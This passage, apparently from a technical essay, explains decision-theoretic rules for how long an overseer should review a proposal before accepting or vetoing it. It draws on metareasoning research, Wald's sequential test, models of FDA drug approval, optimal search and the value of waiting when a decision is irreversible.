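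If she considers only the value of the next step, she therefore stops after one step, however small λ is. But the second step is worth taking whenever λ is below 0.05. At a λ of 0.02, her best policy is to continue until one answer is two ahead, and to give up after thirteen steps if neither is. This policy takes 3.1 steps on average and yields 0.366 after subtracting λ for each step, compared with 0.313 for stopping after one.

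Callaway and colleagues calculated the best policy exactly by starting at the last permitted step and working backwards. They then tested two methods that need less computation against it. The "meta-greedy" policy values each step as though it were the last. Their own method estimates the benefit of the best course of thinking, which lies between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of perfect information. It takes a weighted average of these two benefits and subtracts a weighted penalty for thinking. A computer learns the weights in advance by trying different values in simulated problems and keeping those that earn the most reward.

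The learned rule never did more than 5.19 per cent worse than the best policy. At costs where the best policy took more than one step, the learned rule did between 6.78 and 35.8 per cent better than the meta-greedy policy, and 20.3 per cent better on average. The weights that best fitted the true value of a step changed with its cost. When a step cost 0.001, perfect information had the larger weight, but at 0.1 the one-step value was enough alone. Looking one step ahead is therefore reasonable when the cost of thinking is high, but does the most damage when that cost is low.

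Thinking for as long as possible can be worse than stopping early. In a second problem, the thinker chose among two to five options and decided which of them to think about. Averaged over a range of costs per step, the best policy earned 0.660, the learned rule 0.654, the meta-greedy policy 0.60 and maximum deliberation 0.20. Maximum deliberation scored so low partly because at the highest cost tested, 0.1 a step, two dozen steps cost more than the reward from any option.

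### Why one-step lookahead stops too early

One-step lookahead errs only by stopping too soon. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that whenever one more step of thinking is worthwhile by itself, the best policy also continues. An overseer who finds that the next hour is worth spending can therefore go ahead without further analysis. If she finds that it isn't, she still has to ask whether several hours together would be. She can safely stop only if no position she could reach by thinking further would make the next step worthwhile.

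The method works perfectly when each step improves the decision less than the one before. It fails when early steps are useful only as preparation for later ones. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. Evacuating costs 1, and failing to evacuate costs 20 if the tornado hits the city. The risk starts at 10 per cent, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager will evacuate by default. If a weather simulation shows no serious damage, the risk falls to 5 per cent and the expected cost of staying falls to 1, the same as evacuating. One simulation therefore can't save anything. If a second also shows no serious damage, the risk falls to 3.3 per cent and the expected cost of staying to 0.67. Both simulations show no serious damage 85.5 per cent of the time, so planning for two saves 0.285 on average.

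Reading code has the same structure, since an overseer may spend the whole first hour learning what the parts are called and how they connect. She can correct for this by valuing a block of several hours as one step. She can use the value of perfect information to estimate how large a block to consider, because Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of steps can't exceed that value divided by the cost of a step. In the payment example, the limit is 0.5/0.1, or five hours.

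This limit applies to the average, and the best policy can exceed it in a particular case. Suppose an option has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, and the thinker simulates it to find out which. Whenever she has seen equal numbers of simulated successes and failures, she has the same beliefs she started with. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again now, however many simulations she has already run.

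### The regress

Deciding how long to think about a proposal also takes thought. Savage suspected in 1954 that any formal attempt to treat calculation as an act would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", because an overseer deciding how long to think would first have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) analyse how hard it is for a machine to decide when to keep planning while the world changes around it, such as a drone that must fight the wind as it computes. At every moment the machine can either follow its current plan or improve it. They prove that choosing perfectly between the two is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, which means that the extra work grows no faster than a fixed power of the original work. Perfect metareasoning therefore still takes appreciably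 more computation than the planning it is supposed to reduce. The construction in their proof also runs the planner to the end to see what each step of planning would produce. An overseer would be in the same position if they could learn the value of another hour of reading only by doing the reading.

Other results concern how to choose what to think about. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that has limited time to compute better delivery routes in three cities before its trucks leave. If it has five hours, it does best by spending three on the first city and two on the second. If it has six, it should spend them all on the third. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time among problems like this is NP-complete, even if the company can predict perfectly what each hour will achieve. A method that solved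 every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The division is easy if each extra hour on a problem always helps less than the one before, but they note that many algorithms have a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

The hardest problem Conitzer and Sandholm study is choosing the order of questions about a single object. A robot at the edge of a floor must determine whether the gap ahead is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one question, it should check whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object into the gap and listen, although the sound alone could never settle the matter. The best first question depends on how many others will follow, and in general the problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Conitzer and Sandholm's results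 rule out a fast method that is perfect in every case but leave room for approximate ones, and they do not regard these results as an argument against metareasoning.

### Cheap rules fixed in advance

The philosopher Ian Hacking answered Savage in 1967 by arguing that the effort of deciding how to deliberate can be ignored when it is small. For example, a programmer may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding whether to run an exact or an approximate calculation, when the calculation itself takes a computer hours. The programmer can ignore those ten minutes, so the regress ends there. Icard accepts the example but objects that it doesn't show when the effort of thinking about thinking will be small enough to ignore. He also points out that nobody can consult decision theory before every choice, because consulting it is itself deliberation and the theory sometimes implies that one shouldn't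 deliberate.

The usual solution is to do the time-consuming thinking beforehand. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, look for the best program that a given machine can run, instead of the best deliberation for each decision. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, similarly propose analysing past problem-solving offline to guide decisions about thinking in real time. An overseer might use earlier reviews to set a fixed allowance of reading time for each type of proposal.

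Even a crude rule for how much to think can improve results by more than the effort of using it. Icard simulated agents that faced randomly generated decision problems and drew samples, each a quick mental trial of what might happen, to help them choose. Most of the agents always took the same number of samples. One took between one and fifteen, according to a five-line table based only on the penalty per sample, and incurred the penalty of an extra sample for consulting the table. Over 100,000 runs it averaged 68.5, compared with 67.4 for the best fixed number of samples. In Callaway and colleagues' tornado scenario, choosing which city to simulate next took a few milliseconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing by the learned rule beat spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, even when they added a penalty of a thousandth of an hour for each choice.

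De Sabbata and colleagues trained small language models to decide how much to reason before answering. They rewarded a chain of reasoning for making the correct answer more probable and penalized it for each token, a word or piece of a word. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, then averaged 63.5 per cent on a rescaled measure of accuracy across several sets of questions and used an average of 146 tokens per answer. After a standard training method that ignored length, it scored 61.9 per cent and used 215 tokens. This kind of training needs questions with known answers. A review team would need past proposals whose quality later became clear. Few of these will be vetoed proposals, so a rule learned from them may undervalue the thinking that prevents false vetoes.

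### How people spend their thinking time

The largest test on people comes from chess, where a clock records how long players think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. They estimated the benefit of thinking in each position by comparing the move a chess program chose after a shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. Players thought longer where the deeper search improved the move more. This relationship was stronger among better players, and also when the analysis used only information that a player had at the time.

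The measure is rough, because the program predicts only about 35 to 40 per cent of human moves and a person may benefit from thinking in different positions than the program does, but it works as an average over millions of moves. Players could produce the same pattern with habits learned from experience, as the learned rules do, so the result does not imply that players calculate the value of computation.

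People also depart from the ideal. Players on the chess site Lichess adjust their attention less than a perfectly rational player would, and Russek and colleagues cite Bhui (2019) and Oud and colleagues (2016) as challenging the view that people balance accuracy against the time it takes. Deciding how long to think is also easier to learn in chess, because players see the clock, play thousands of games and soon discover their blunders. An overseer who vetoes the payment change after one fruitless hour may never find out that a second hour would have shown it to be good.

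## When to stop investigating

A stopping rule lets an overseer decide, after each piece of evidence or step in her reasoning, whether to accept the proposal, veto it or continue investigating. If she instead fixes the length of the review in advance, she will sometimes continue long after the answer is clear and sometimes stop just before it is.

### Wald's two thresholds

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard stopping rule during the Second World War, to help the American armed forces inspect supplies without unnecessary testing, and published it in *Sequential Analysis* (1947). The overseer runs checks one at a time. After each check, she divides the probability of the results so far if the proposal is good by their probability if it is bad. She accepts the proposal when this likelihood ratio reaches an upper threshold, vetoes it when the ratio falls to a lower one, and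 otherwise runs another check.

To set the thresholds, she chooses the error rates she can tolerate. Let m be the largest share of bad proposals that she is willing to accept, and v the largest share of good proposals that she is willing to veto. Wald's rule is then:

**accept when the ratio reaches (1 − v)/m, and veto when it falls to v/(1 − m).**

To see why, call the upper threshold A. Any series of results that ends in acceptance is at least A times as probable for a good proposal as for a bad one. The same holds for all such series combined, so the share of good proposals she accepts is at least A times the share of bad ones. If she accepts a share 1 − v of the good ones, she accepts at most (1 − v)/A of the bad ones. Setting this limit equal to m gives A = (1 − v)/m. The same argument for vetoes gives the lower threshold. Both formulas are approximate because the ratio usually jumps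 a little past a threshold instead of landing on it.

Suppose the overseer wants to accept at most 1 per cent of bad proposals and veto at most 5 per cent of good ones. She accepts once the likelihood ratio of good to bad reaches 0.95/0.01, which is 95, and vetoes once it falls to 0.05/0.99, which is about 1/20. A good proposal passes each check two thirds of the time and a bad one passes one third of the time, so each pass doubles the ratio and each failure halves it. A pass and a failure cancel out, so she only has to count the difference. Six net passes bring the ratio to 64, which isn't enough, and seven bring it to 128. Four net failures bring it to 1/16, which isn't low enough, and five bring it to 1/32. She therefore accepts at seven net passes and vetoes at five net failures.

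Both thresholds are slightly stricter than they need to be, so her error rates are lower than she asked for. She accepts 0.76 per cent of bad proposals and vetoes 3.1 per cent of good ones. On average, a good proposal gains a third of a net pass per check and finishes 6.6 net passes ahead, so its review takes about 20 checks. A bad one loses net passes at the same rate, but the veto threshold is closer, so its review takes about 15.

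An overseer who fixed the number of checks beforehand would need 35 to stay within the same limits, and would accept any proposal that passed at least 19. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer checks on average, whether the proposal is good or bad. A particular review can still run well past 35 checks, and Wald's rule sets no upper limit.

### Deriving the thresholds from the stakes

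Wald's formulas don't include p or the gains and losses, so the overseer has to choose m and v some other way. In 1949 Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved a version in which the thresholds follow from her beliefs, her possible gains and losses, and what she gives up to make a check.

Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, accepting it gains 1 if it is good and loses 9 if it is bad, and each of the checks above reduces the payoff by 0.01. The best plan is to accept at eight net passes and veto at four net failures. Four net passes are enough to bring the risk that the proposal is bad below 10 per cent, where accepting beats vetoing, but it is better still to keep checking. The plan's expected payoff is 0.284 after subtracting the checks, compared with 0.5 for free and perfect information.

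However, she shouldn't stop at four, when the risk is still 5.9 per cent. A bad proposal does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, so it is worth continuing until the risk is 0.4 per cent. She would veto by default at any risk above 10 per cent, but she keeps checking until it reaches 94 per cent because checks take little effort and a few more might save a good proposal from a veto. The two stopping levels don't depend on the p she starts with, but with a lower p she would have needed fewer passes to accept and more failures to veto.

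Both versions assume that each check is independent evidence. If all the checks share a blind spot, seven passes may be little more evidence than one. Both versions also assume that every proposal is one of two known types. If a proposal is in between and passes half the time, its count has no tendency to rise or fall. Under Wald's thresholds, its review then takes 35 checks on average, more than for a clearly good or clearly bad proposal, and ends in acceptance five times in twelve. If accepting such a proposal is about as good as vetoing it, the overseer does the most checks on proposals for which the verdict hardly matters.

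### Why the thresholds can narrow

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show how to avoid this waste. They compare two people choosing between two options, such as rival designs for the same part. Both receive a steady stream of noisy evidence and lose a fixed amount for each unit of time they spend. One knows how much better the better design is, but not which one it is. This is Wald's problem, and the best thresholds for stopping stay constant over time. If the evidence is evenly balanced after a long time, she attributes that to noise and is in the same position as when she started.

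The other person doesn't know how large the difference is. To her, a long stretch of balanced evidence suggests that the designs are nearly equal, so she should pick one and stop. Her estimates also become harder to move as evidence accumulates, which makes each further hour worth less. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the difference she should require between her two estimates shrinks steadily towards zero. For long reviews, their approximation puts it at about

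s²/(2cn),

where s is the variance that remains in her estimate of each design's value, n is the variance of the noise in the evidence, and c is the cost per unit of time. When she has halved her remaining variance, she should settle for a quarter of the difference.

Whether an overseer should let her thresholds narrow therefore depends on what she is unsure of. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that values follow a bell curve, so small differences are common. But a command might have only two possible outcomes, saving ten minutes or destroying a day's work. If checks on that command keep giving mixed results, the stakes are as high as they were at the start, so those results give her no reason to narrow her thresholds. Thresholds can narrow for other reasons, such as an approaching deadline.

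The model also predicts that quick decisions will be right more often than slow ones, provided the decision-maker's initial beliefs are correct. She has more information when she decides late, but she decides early when the evidence is clear, which happens more often in easy cases. A manager who checks an overseer's past reviews may therefore find that the longest ones were wrong most often. This doesn't mean the overseer should have stopped sooner, because she would have made even more mistakes on the hard cases with less review.

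In laboratory experiments on simple choices, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a narrowing threshold of roughly this shape described more participants than a constant one did. But they also prove that any thresholds can be the best ones, depending on how the burden of continuing to deliberate changes over time. Records of how long reviews took and how they ended therefore can't show that an overseer stops at the right moments unless someone also knows what her time was worth.

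### A regulator who learns by waiting

In Wald's model, the overseer can accept or veto at any point, and either decision is final. A drug regulator, by contrast, can refuse a drug today and approve it next year, but an approval is hard to reverse. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models this case with the FDA in mind.

1. **Danger.** Each drug harms people at some constant rate, μ, which the agency doesn't know. It knows only how danger varies across drugs in general.
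2. **Evidence.** The harm observed in trials up to time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t). The first term is a steady drift and the second a random wander (a Brownian motion), whose size depends on σ. A dangerous drug can look safe for a while, and a safe one dangerous.
3. **Learning.** The agency's estimate of μ is a weighted average of what it expected beforehand and the rate of harm it has observed. The weight on the observations grows with time, and the remaining uncertainty, S(t), shrinks.
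4. **Approval.** Approving brings a one-off payoff, A, from satisfied patients and their political allies, and then costs the agency μ per unit of time in lost reputation. With a discount rate of δ, the lifetime cost is μ/δ, so the two sides balance when μ equals δA.

An agency that simply compared costs with benefits would approve as soon as its estimate of danger fell below δA. Carpenter proves that it should hold out for a lower estimate:

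approval barrier = δA − (S(t)²/2σ²) × F″.

F is the value of being free to approve later, and F″ measures how sharply that value curves as the estimate changes. The whole subtracted term represents the value of waiting. It shrinks to zero as uncertainty does, so the barrier rises towards δA during the review.

A simpler case with round numbers shows why the agency waits. Suppose δA is 10, and the agency thinks a drug's danger is equally likely to be 4 or 14, for an average of 9. Approving now brings an expected net benefit of 1 a year, worth 10 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If the agency waits a year and learns which it is, it will approve only if the danger is 4. It then has a one-in-two chance of gaining 6 a year, for an average of 3 a year, worth 27 after allowing for the delay. Approving now passes the cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth almost three times as much.

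The agency in the model isn't averse to risk, so its caution comes entirely from what it could still learn and from being unable to undo an approval. Carpenter treats approval as irreversible because withdrawing a harmful drug doesn't restore the agency's reputation after a public mistake. An engineer who can reverse a software change in a minute, before it has done any damage, has much less reason to wait.

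In the model, the agency cannot reject a drug, but it never approves some drugs because their estimated danger never falls to the barrier. Carpenter notes that the FDA worked in much the same way. It declared a drug "not approvable" and left the company free to return with more data, as Kelsey had done with thalidomide. The model also implies that the agency should very rarely approve a drug in the first days of a review, when it knows least about the drug and so gains most from waiting.

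### Why familiar firms get faster decisions

Carpenter then lets firms differ in how careful they are. A careless manufacturer makes all its drugs somewhat more dangerous, and the agency can learn how careless a firm is only from its earlier applications. The more of a firm's applications the agency has seen, the less uncertain it is about the next one. Waiting is then less valuable, so the barrier is higher and the firm gets its approvals sooner.

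This can hold even if what the agency has learned is mildly unfavourable. The drug above, from an unknown firm, has an estimated danger of 9 that could turn out to be 4 or 14. A familiar firm with a slightly poor record submits another drug. The agency estimates its danger at 9.2 and knows from experience that the true figure will be 8.7 or 9.7. Both figures are below 10, so nothing the agency could learn would change its decision. It should approve the second drug at once and delay its decision on the first, even though the first has the lower estimated danger.

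A bad enough record outweighs this advantage, because it raises the estimate by more than familiarity raises the barrier. The benefit of familiarity also fades faster during a review than the harm from a poor record, so Carpenter's result holds for drugs that are approved fairly early. The result concerns only approved drugs.

Economists had long observed that large firms got quicker approvals, and many attributed this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. George Stigler, who made the theory famous, advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter's model is a direct objection to that advice. In the model, an agency that treats all firms neutrally still approves large ones faster, because it has seen more of their applications. Both explanations can be true, and Carpenter shows that a firm's political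 influence would add to its advantage.

In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested whether the FDA approved drugs faster when it was more familiar with the firm. They studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, although only 538 had data on the firm. Approval took about 25 months on average, and the wait was about three months shorter for firms with six more previous submissions (one standard deviation). Familiarity accounted for between 30 and 55 per cent of large firms' advantage.

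Regulatory capture explained the same data poorly. Foreign firms, which can't contribute directly to American election campaigns, got approvals about two months faster than domestic ones, and older firms did worse than younger ones. Lobbying had almost no consistent relationship with speed after the analysts controlled for previous submissions, but they had lobbying figures only from 1997 and 1998 and used them for two decades.

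Experience could also shorten reviews because the firm has learned how to write an application. Carpenter and colleagues doubt this because each extra submission helped merged firms more. A merged firm keeps its regulatory staff, so the FDA is the one that has to learn about it. This evidence is indirect. It is harder to rule out that firms with many submissions make better drugs, and Carpenter acknowledges that separating this explanation from familiarity would require data on the drugs' actual quality. The study therefore supports the claim that familiar firms get faster decisions, but not the more surprising claim that they do so with below-average safety records.

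### The first drug and the tenth

The model also predicts that later drugs for a disease wait longer for approval, regardless of which firm makes them. Patients with no treatment press the agency for one, and largely stop once they have it. If each new drug helps half of the patients who take it, half as many untreated patients press for the second drug as for the first, and a quarter as many for the third. The payoff from approval falls, and the barrier falls with it. The largest difference is between the first drug and the second.

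Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested whether later entrants wait longer for approval, using 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Later entrants did wait longer, with an extra 3.6 months for each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry. Characteristics of the disease explained the size of the effect better than characteristics of the firms. This fits pressure from patients better than regulatory capture, because if the first firms in a market were using their influence to hold back competitors, the characteristics of the firms should have explained the effect.

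The 766-drug study gives reasons for caution about the size of the effect. In that study, the tenth drug for a disease waited only about two months longer than the first, and the difference disappeared when the analysts compared drugs within broad categories of disease. They also found that including unapproved drugs more than doubled the estimated advantage of large firms. The later study used only approved drugs, so its figure of 3.6 months could be much too high or much too low.

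Medical devices show the reverse pattern. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) finds that the first device of its kind spends 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in regulatory approval than those that follow. A learning regulator could also behave this way, since it knows least about the first device. But approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so if uncertainty caused the delay, it must have been uncertainty about something else. The order of entry can evidently affect both how much a regulator has to learn and how much pressure it is under, and the model alone can't predict which will matter more.

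Carpenter takes the applications as given, while Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* lets firms decide how much to test before they submit.

### Choosing among rival proposals

When an overseer has several proposals for the same job and can accept only one, she has to decide which to inspect first as well as when to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman solved one form of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), where the options are closed boxes. Opening a box has a cost and reveals what the contents are worth, and the searcher can keep only a box that she has opened.

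Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, z, which solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box and x is the uncertain value inside. If the searcher already had something worth exactly z, she would be indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. The best policy is to open boxes in order of their reservation values, highest first, and to stop when the best value found so far is higher than every reservation value that remains.

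Suppose an engineer needs one of two software patches, and each inspection subtracts 1 from her total. Patch A is equally likely to be worth 12 or 4, and patch B is equally likely to be worth 11 or nothing. For A, ½(12 − z) = 1, so z is 10. For B, z is 9. She should therefore inspect A first, accept it if it is worth 12, and otherwise inspect B and take the better one. This plan is worth 8.25 on average, compared with 8 if she starts with B.

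In *Whether or Not to Open Pandora's Box* (2018), Laura Doval changes one rule, so that the searcher may take a box without opening it. The engineer could now accept A unread, for an average of 8. She does better by inspecting B first, accepting it if it is worth 11, and otherwise accepting A unread. This is worth 8.5, more than Weitzman's plan, in which she inspects A first. A still has the higher reservation value, but it is also the better patch to accept unread, and she would lose that benefit by inspecting it first.

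Doval's problem, in which the overseer may accept a proposal without inspecting it, is harder than Weitzman's. In Weitzman's problem, each proposal's reservation value depends only on that proposal, so an overseer with fifty proposals can calculate fifty numbers and sort them. In Doval's, the value of inspecting one proposal depends on which others she could fall back on, and inspecting a proposal removes the option of accepting it uninspected. She has to compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of proposals. Doval identifies conditions under which simple policies are still the best, but no rule as simple as Weitzman's works in every case. Hu Fu, Jiawei Li and Daogao Liu proved in 2023 that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, though they also gave a method that comes as close to the best result as the overseer wants, with closer approximations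 requiring more computation.

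## How review effort should grow with the stakes

Suppose an overseer has two proposals to review, and a mistake in the second would do ten times as much damage as a mistake in the first. If each hour of review is equally effective, she should give the second proposal only a few more hours than the first. If some flaws are very hard to find, she may need to give it several times as many hours. If some are impossible to find, she may do better to veto the second proposal without reading it.

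### The logarithmic rule

Assume that every hour of review catches the same share of the bad proposals that earlier hours missed. After n hours, the chance of missing a bad proposal is e^(−nD), where D is the discriminating power of the review. At a D of 0.5, each hour catches about 39 per cent of the bad proposals that remain. Assume also that good proposals always pass, and that the overseer accepts whatever passes. Her expected loss without review is pL, so with n hours at c per hour her total cost is

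cn + pL·e^(−nD).

Extra review costs c per hour and reduces the expected loss at a rate of pLD·e^(−nD). She should stop when these are equal, which gives

**n = (1/D) ln(pLD/c).**

If pL is less than c/D, she shouldn't review at all. With c at 1 and D at 0.5, the rule gives these results:

| Expected loss without review (pL) | Hours of review | Expected loss after review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 2 |
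| 1,000 | 12.4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 17.0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 26.2 | 2 |

Each tenfold increase in the stakes adds 4.6 hours of review. The remaining expected loss is always c/D, because the overseer keeps reviewing until another hour would save no more than it costs.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove a more general version in which a review can also lead the overseer to veto a good proposal. Both kinds of error eventually shrink at the same exponential rate, so the number of observations worth buying grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the stakes to the price of an observation. If there are many possible states of the world, the rate depends on the two that are hardest to tell apart. They suggest aircraft tests and the last phase of drug trials as cases where one more observation costs very little compared with what is at stake.

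Their buyer chooses the number of observations in advance. In the earlier example of Wald's test, a good proposal passed each check two thirds of the time and a bad one a third of the time. With those checks, a tenfold increase in the stakes adds a little under 39 checks to a review of fixed length. If the overseer can stop early, it adds only about ten checks for a good proposal, because a threshold ten times as strict takes three or four more net passes to reach. The rule applies only when the stakes are high enough. *The demand for information* (2008) finds that as the price of evidence falls, demand is zero at first and becomes logarithmic only later.

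Okumoto and Goel used the same formula in 1980 to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella applied it to a record of 397 faults. They assumed that fixing a fault cost $100 before release and $15,000 afterwards, and they updated their estimates as the faults came in. Releasing the software when the formula first recommended it would have cost 21 per cent more than releasing it at the best time in hindsight. Waiting for another twenty updates would have cut the excess to about 5 per cent. This is one data set with invented costs, but an overseer also has to estimate D and p from the flaws she has found so far.

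### When some flaws are harder to find than others

The rule uses a single D for every flaw. In practice, reviewers find the easy flaws first, so each hour of review catches a smaller share of the remaining flaws than the last.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in language models that repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power law, because the models had only a tiny chance per attempt of solving some of them. If flaws vary in the same way in how hard they are to find, a reviewer's average miss rate will also fall as a power law.

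Suppose D varies from flaw to flaw, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. The average miss rate after n hours is then 1/(1 + 0.5n). The overseer should spend 43 hours when pL is 1,000 and 139 hours when it is 10,000, and the expected loss after review rises from 45 to 141. The hours and the expected loss now both grow roughly with the square root of the stakes.

Security flaws in software seem closer to this case than to the logarithmic one. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models their discovery rate as a power law, in which some flaws take a very long time to surface. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes Ozment and Schechter's study of the OpenBSD operating system. Reports of flaws in the original code declined over seven and a half years, but the median flaw had survived for at least 2.6 years. D can also fall because proposers become more capable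 than their overseers.

### Flaws that no amount of review would find

Now suppose that a share u of bad proposals have flaws that the overseer's methods can't detect, however long she spends. Her miss rate can't fall below u, and the best she can do leaves an expected loss of

upL + c/D.

The first term grows in proportion to the stakes, while the second stays the same. Setting u to 1 per cent hardly changes the best length of review, which is still about 12.4 hours when pL is 1,000 and 17.0 hours when it is 10,000. But the expected loss after review is now 12 in the first case and 102 in the second.

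With a floor like this, a veto can be better than any amount of review. Suppose the expected gain from accepting good proposals, (1 − p)G, is 100. With a floor of 1 per cent, the overseer should veto without review once pL passes about 8,100. Without a floor, she should keep reviewing and accepting until pL reaches about 4 × 10²¹. A very small error in u can therefore matter more than a large error in D or c.

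The overseer can't learn u from her reviews, because it comes from flaws that they don't find. *STADS* (2018) estimates the risk that remains after a program has survived a long series of automated tests, but its guarantee covers only flaws that the tests could have detected. It also quotes a conjecture by Hamlet and Voas that reliability beyond 100 million runs without a failure will probably remain untestable. Planting known bad proposals among the real ones gives some evidence, but only about flaws that somebody has thought of. If reviewers caught all of 300 planted proposals, the overseer could be 95 per cent confident that they miss less than about 1 per cent of similar proposals. With an expected gain of 100 and a pL of a million, she would need a floor below 0.007 per cent, and showing that would take more than 40,000 planted proposals.

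Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they share a blind spot. Three reviewers who each independently miss 10 per cent of bad proposals will together miss 0.1 per cent. If all three are blind to the same 2 per cent, together they miss slightly more than 2 per cent. At high stakes, the overseer should therefore spend her next hour on a different kind of check. With pL at 10,000 and the usual review already at its best length, another hour of that review reduces the expected loss by about 1, while a new check that halved a 1 per cent floor on the miss rate would reduce it by 50.

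### Losses without a limit or a price

The floor supports the strongest precautionary argument for a veto. Nobody can demonstrate that a review misses fewer than one catastrophe in a billion, and if the possible loss has no upper limit, any chance of missing it outweighs any finite gain. On this view, the overseer should veto such a proposal without trying to calculate p or L.

One objection to the precautionary argument is that vetoes also do harm. An agency that refuses a vaccine during a pandemic may itself cause a catastrophe. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) recalls the activists who protested outside the FDA in 1988, when AIDS was killing tens of thousands of people a year. They chanted, "Hey, hey, FDA, how many people have you killed today?" If both choices could lead to unlimited losses, the precautionary argument supports neither, and the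 overseer has to compare probabilities. In the model, G already includes the harm from a veto. The precautionary argument is therefore most convincing when a refusal leaves people no worse off than before and the overseer can accept the proposal later.

Many losses, such as the extinction of a species, are finite but have no agreed value. The overseer can instead work out how large L would have to be to change her verdict. In the example with a floor of 1 per cent, if p is also 1 per cent, she should veto if the loss would be more than about 8,000 times the gain. People who could never agree on a loss's exact value may still agree on whether it exceeds that threshold.

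### When acceptance can't be undone

If the overseer can reverse an acceptance, her loss depends on how soon she discovers the mistake. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one, because whoever makes it can't use what they learn later to change it. Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of staying free to act on later information.

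Suppose a proposal would run for two years, and the chance p that it is bad is 40 per cent. It gains 10 a year if it is good and loses 14 a year if it is bad. On average it gains 0.4 a year, so accepting it seems better than vetoing it. But after one year everyone will know whether it is good.

- If acceptance is permanent, accepting now is worth 0.8. Waiting a year and then accepting only a good proposal is worth 6. An overseer who forgot that she was going to learn something would value waiting at only 0.4, and the other 5.6 is the quasi-option value.
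- If she can reverse her acceptance for free, she should accept now. She gains 0.4 on average in the first year and 6 in the second.
- If reversing a bad proposal costs 5, accepting now is worth 4.4, so she should wait. Waiting is better whenever reversal costs more than 1.

All this assumes that the evidence will arrive whether or not she accepts. If only using the proposal can reveal whether it is good, waiting is worth just 0.4, and she should accept now even if reversal costs 5. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model such a case, in which further information about an activity's effect on others becomes available only after it has begun, when undoing it is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider.

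### Accepting and keeping watch

Testing a product before release costs money but exposes few people to harm. Monitoring it after release may cost nothing directly, but if the product is bad, the harm accumulates in the meantime. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models both, using three thresholds for the probability that a product is good. The overseer rejects the product below the lowest threshold, releases it above the highest, and tests it in between. After release she keeps monitoring it, and withdraws it if the probability falls to the middle threshold. She will keep a product in use for a while even when she expects it to do slightly more harm than good, because its use produces evidence.

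Monitoring reduces the review a proposal needs beforehand when harm builds up gradually. Suppose a software fault would corrupt records worth 100 a day. If nobody noticed for a year, L would be 36,500, but if monitoring finds such faults after two days on average, L is 200. With p at 10 per cent, and c and D as before, the logarithmic rule gives 15 hours of review without monitoring and 4.6 with it. Monitoring doesn't reduce the review needed if the harm happens all at once, as when a command deletes the only copy of a database.

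Henry and colleagues then suppose that a firm does the testing and earns the same from the product whether it is good or bad. Without regulation, the firm would release the product at once and never withdraw it. If the firm receives all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for the full damage from a bad one gives it the right incentives. If other people receive much of the benefit, as with a vaccine, full liability makes the firm give up testing too early and withdraw the product too readily. When those outside benefits are large enough, the best policy is to remove liability and set the standards for approval and withdrawal somewhat lower than if the overseer controlled the testing herself. Henry and colleagues note that several governments promised legal indemnity to makers of COVID-19 vaccines.

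The model assumes that withdrawing a product costs nothing, whereas Carpenter's model of the FDA assumes that approval is irreversible. Drugs seem to lie between the two. Henry and colleagues themselves note that the difficulty of monitoring drugs after approval prevents timely withdrawals. An overseer who can't rely on noticing harm, or on acting when she does, should do more of her investigating before approval.

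Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar sequence for AI. The regulator decides whether to release a system immediately or try it in a restricted setting first. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. They argue that a tax on expected harm would not be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

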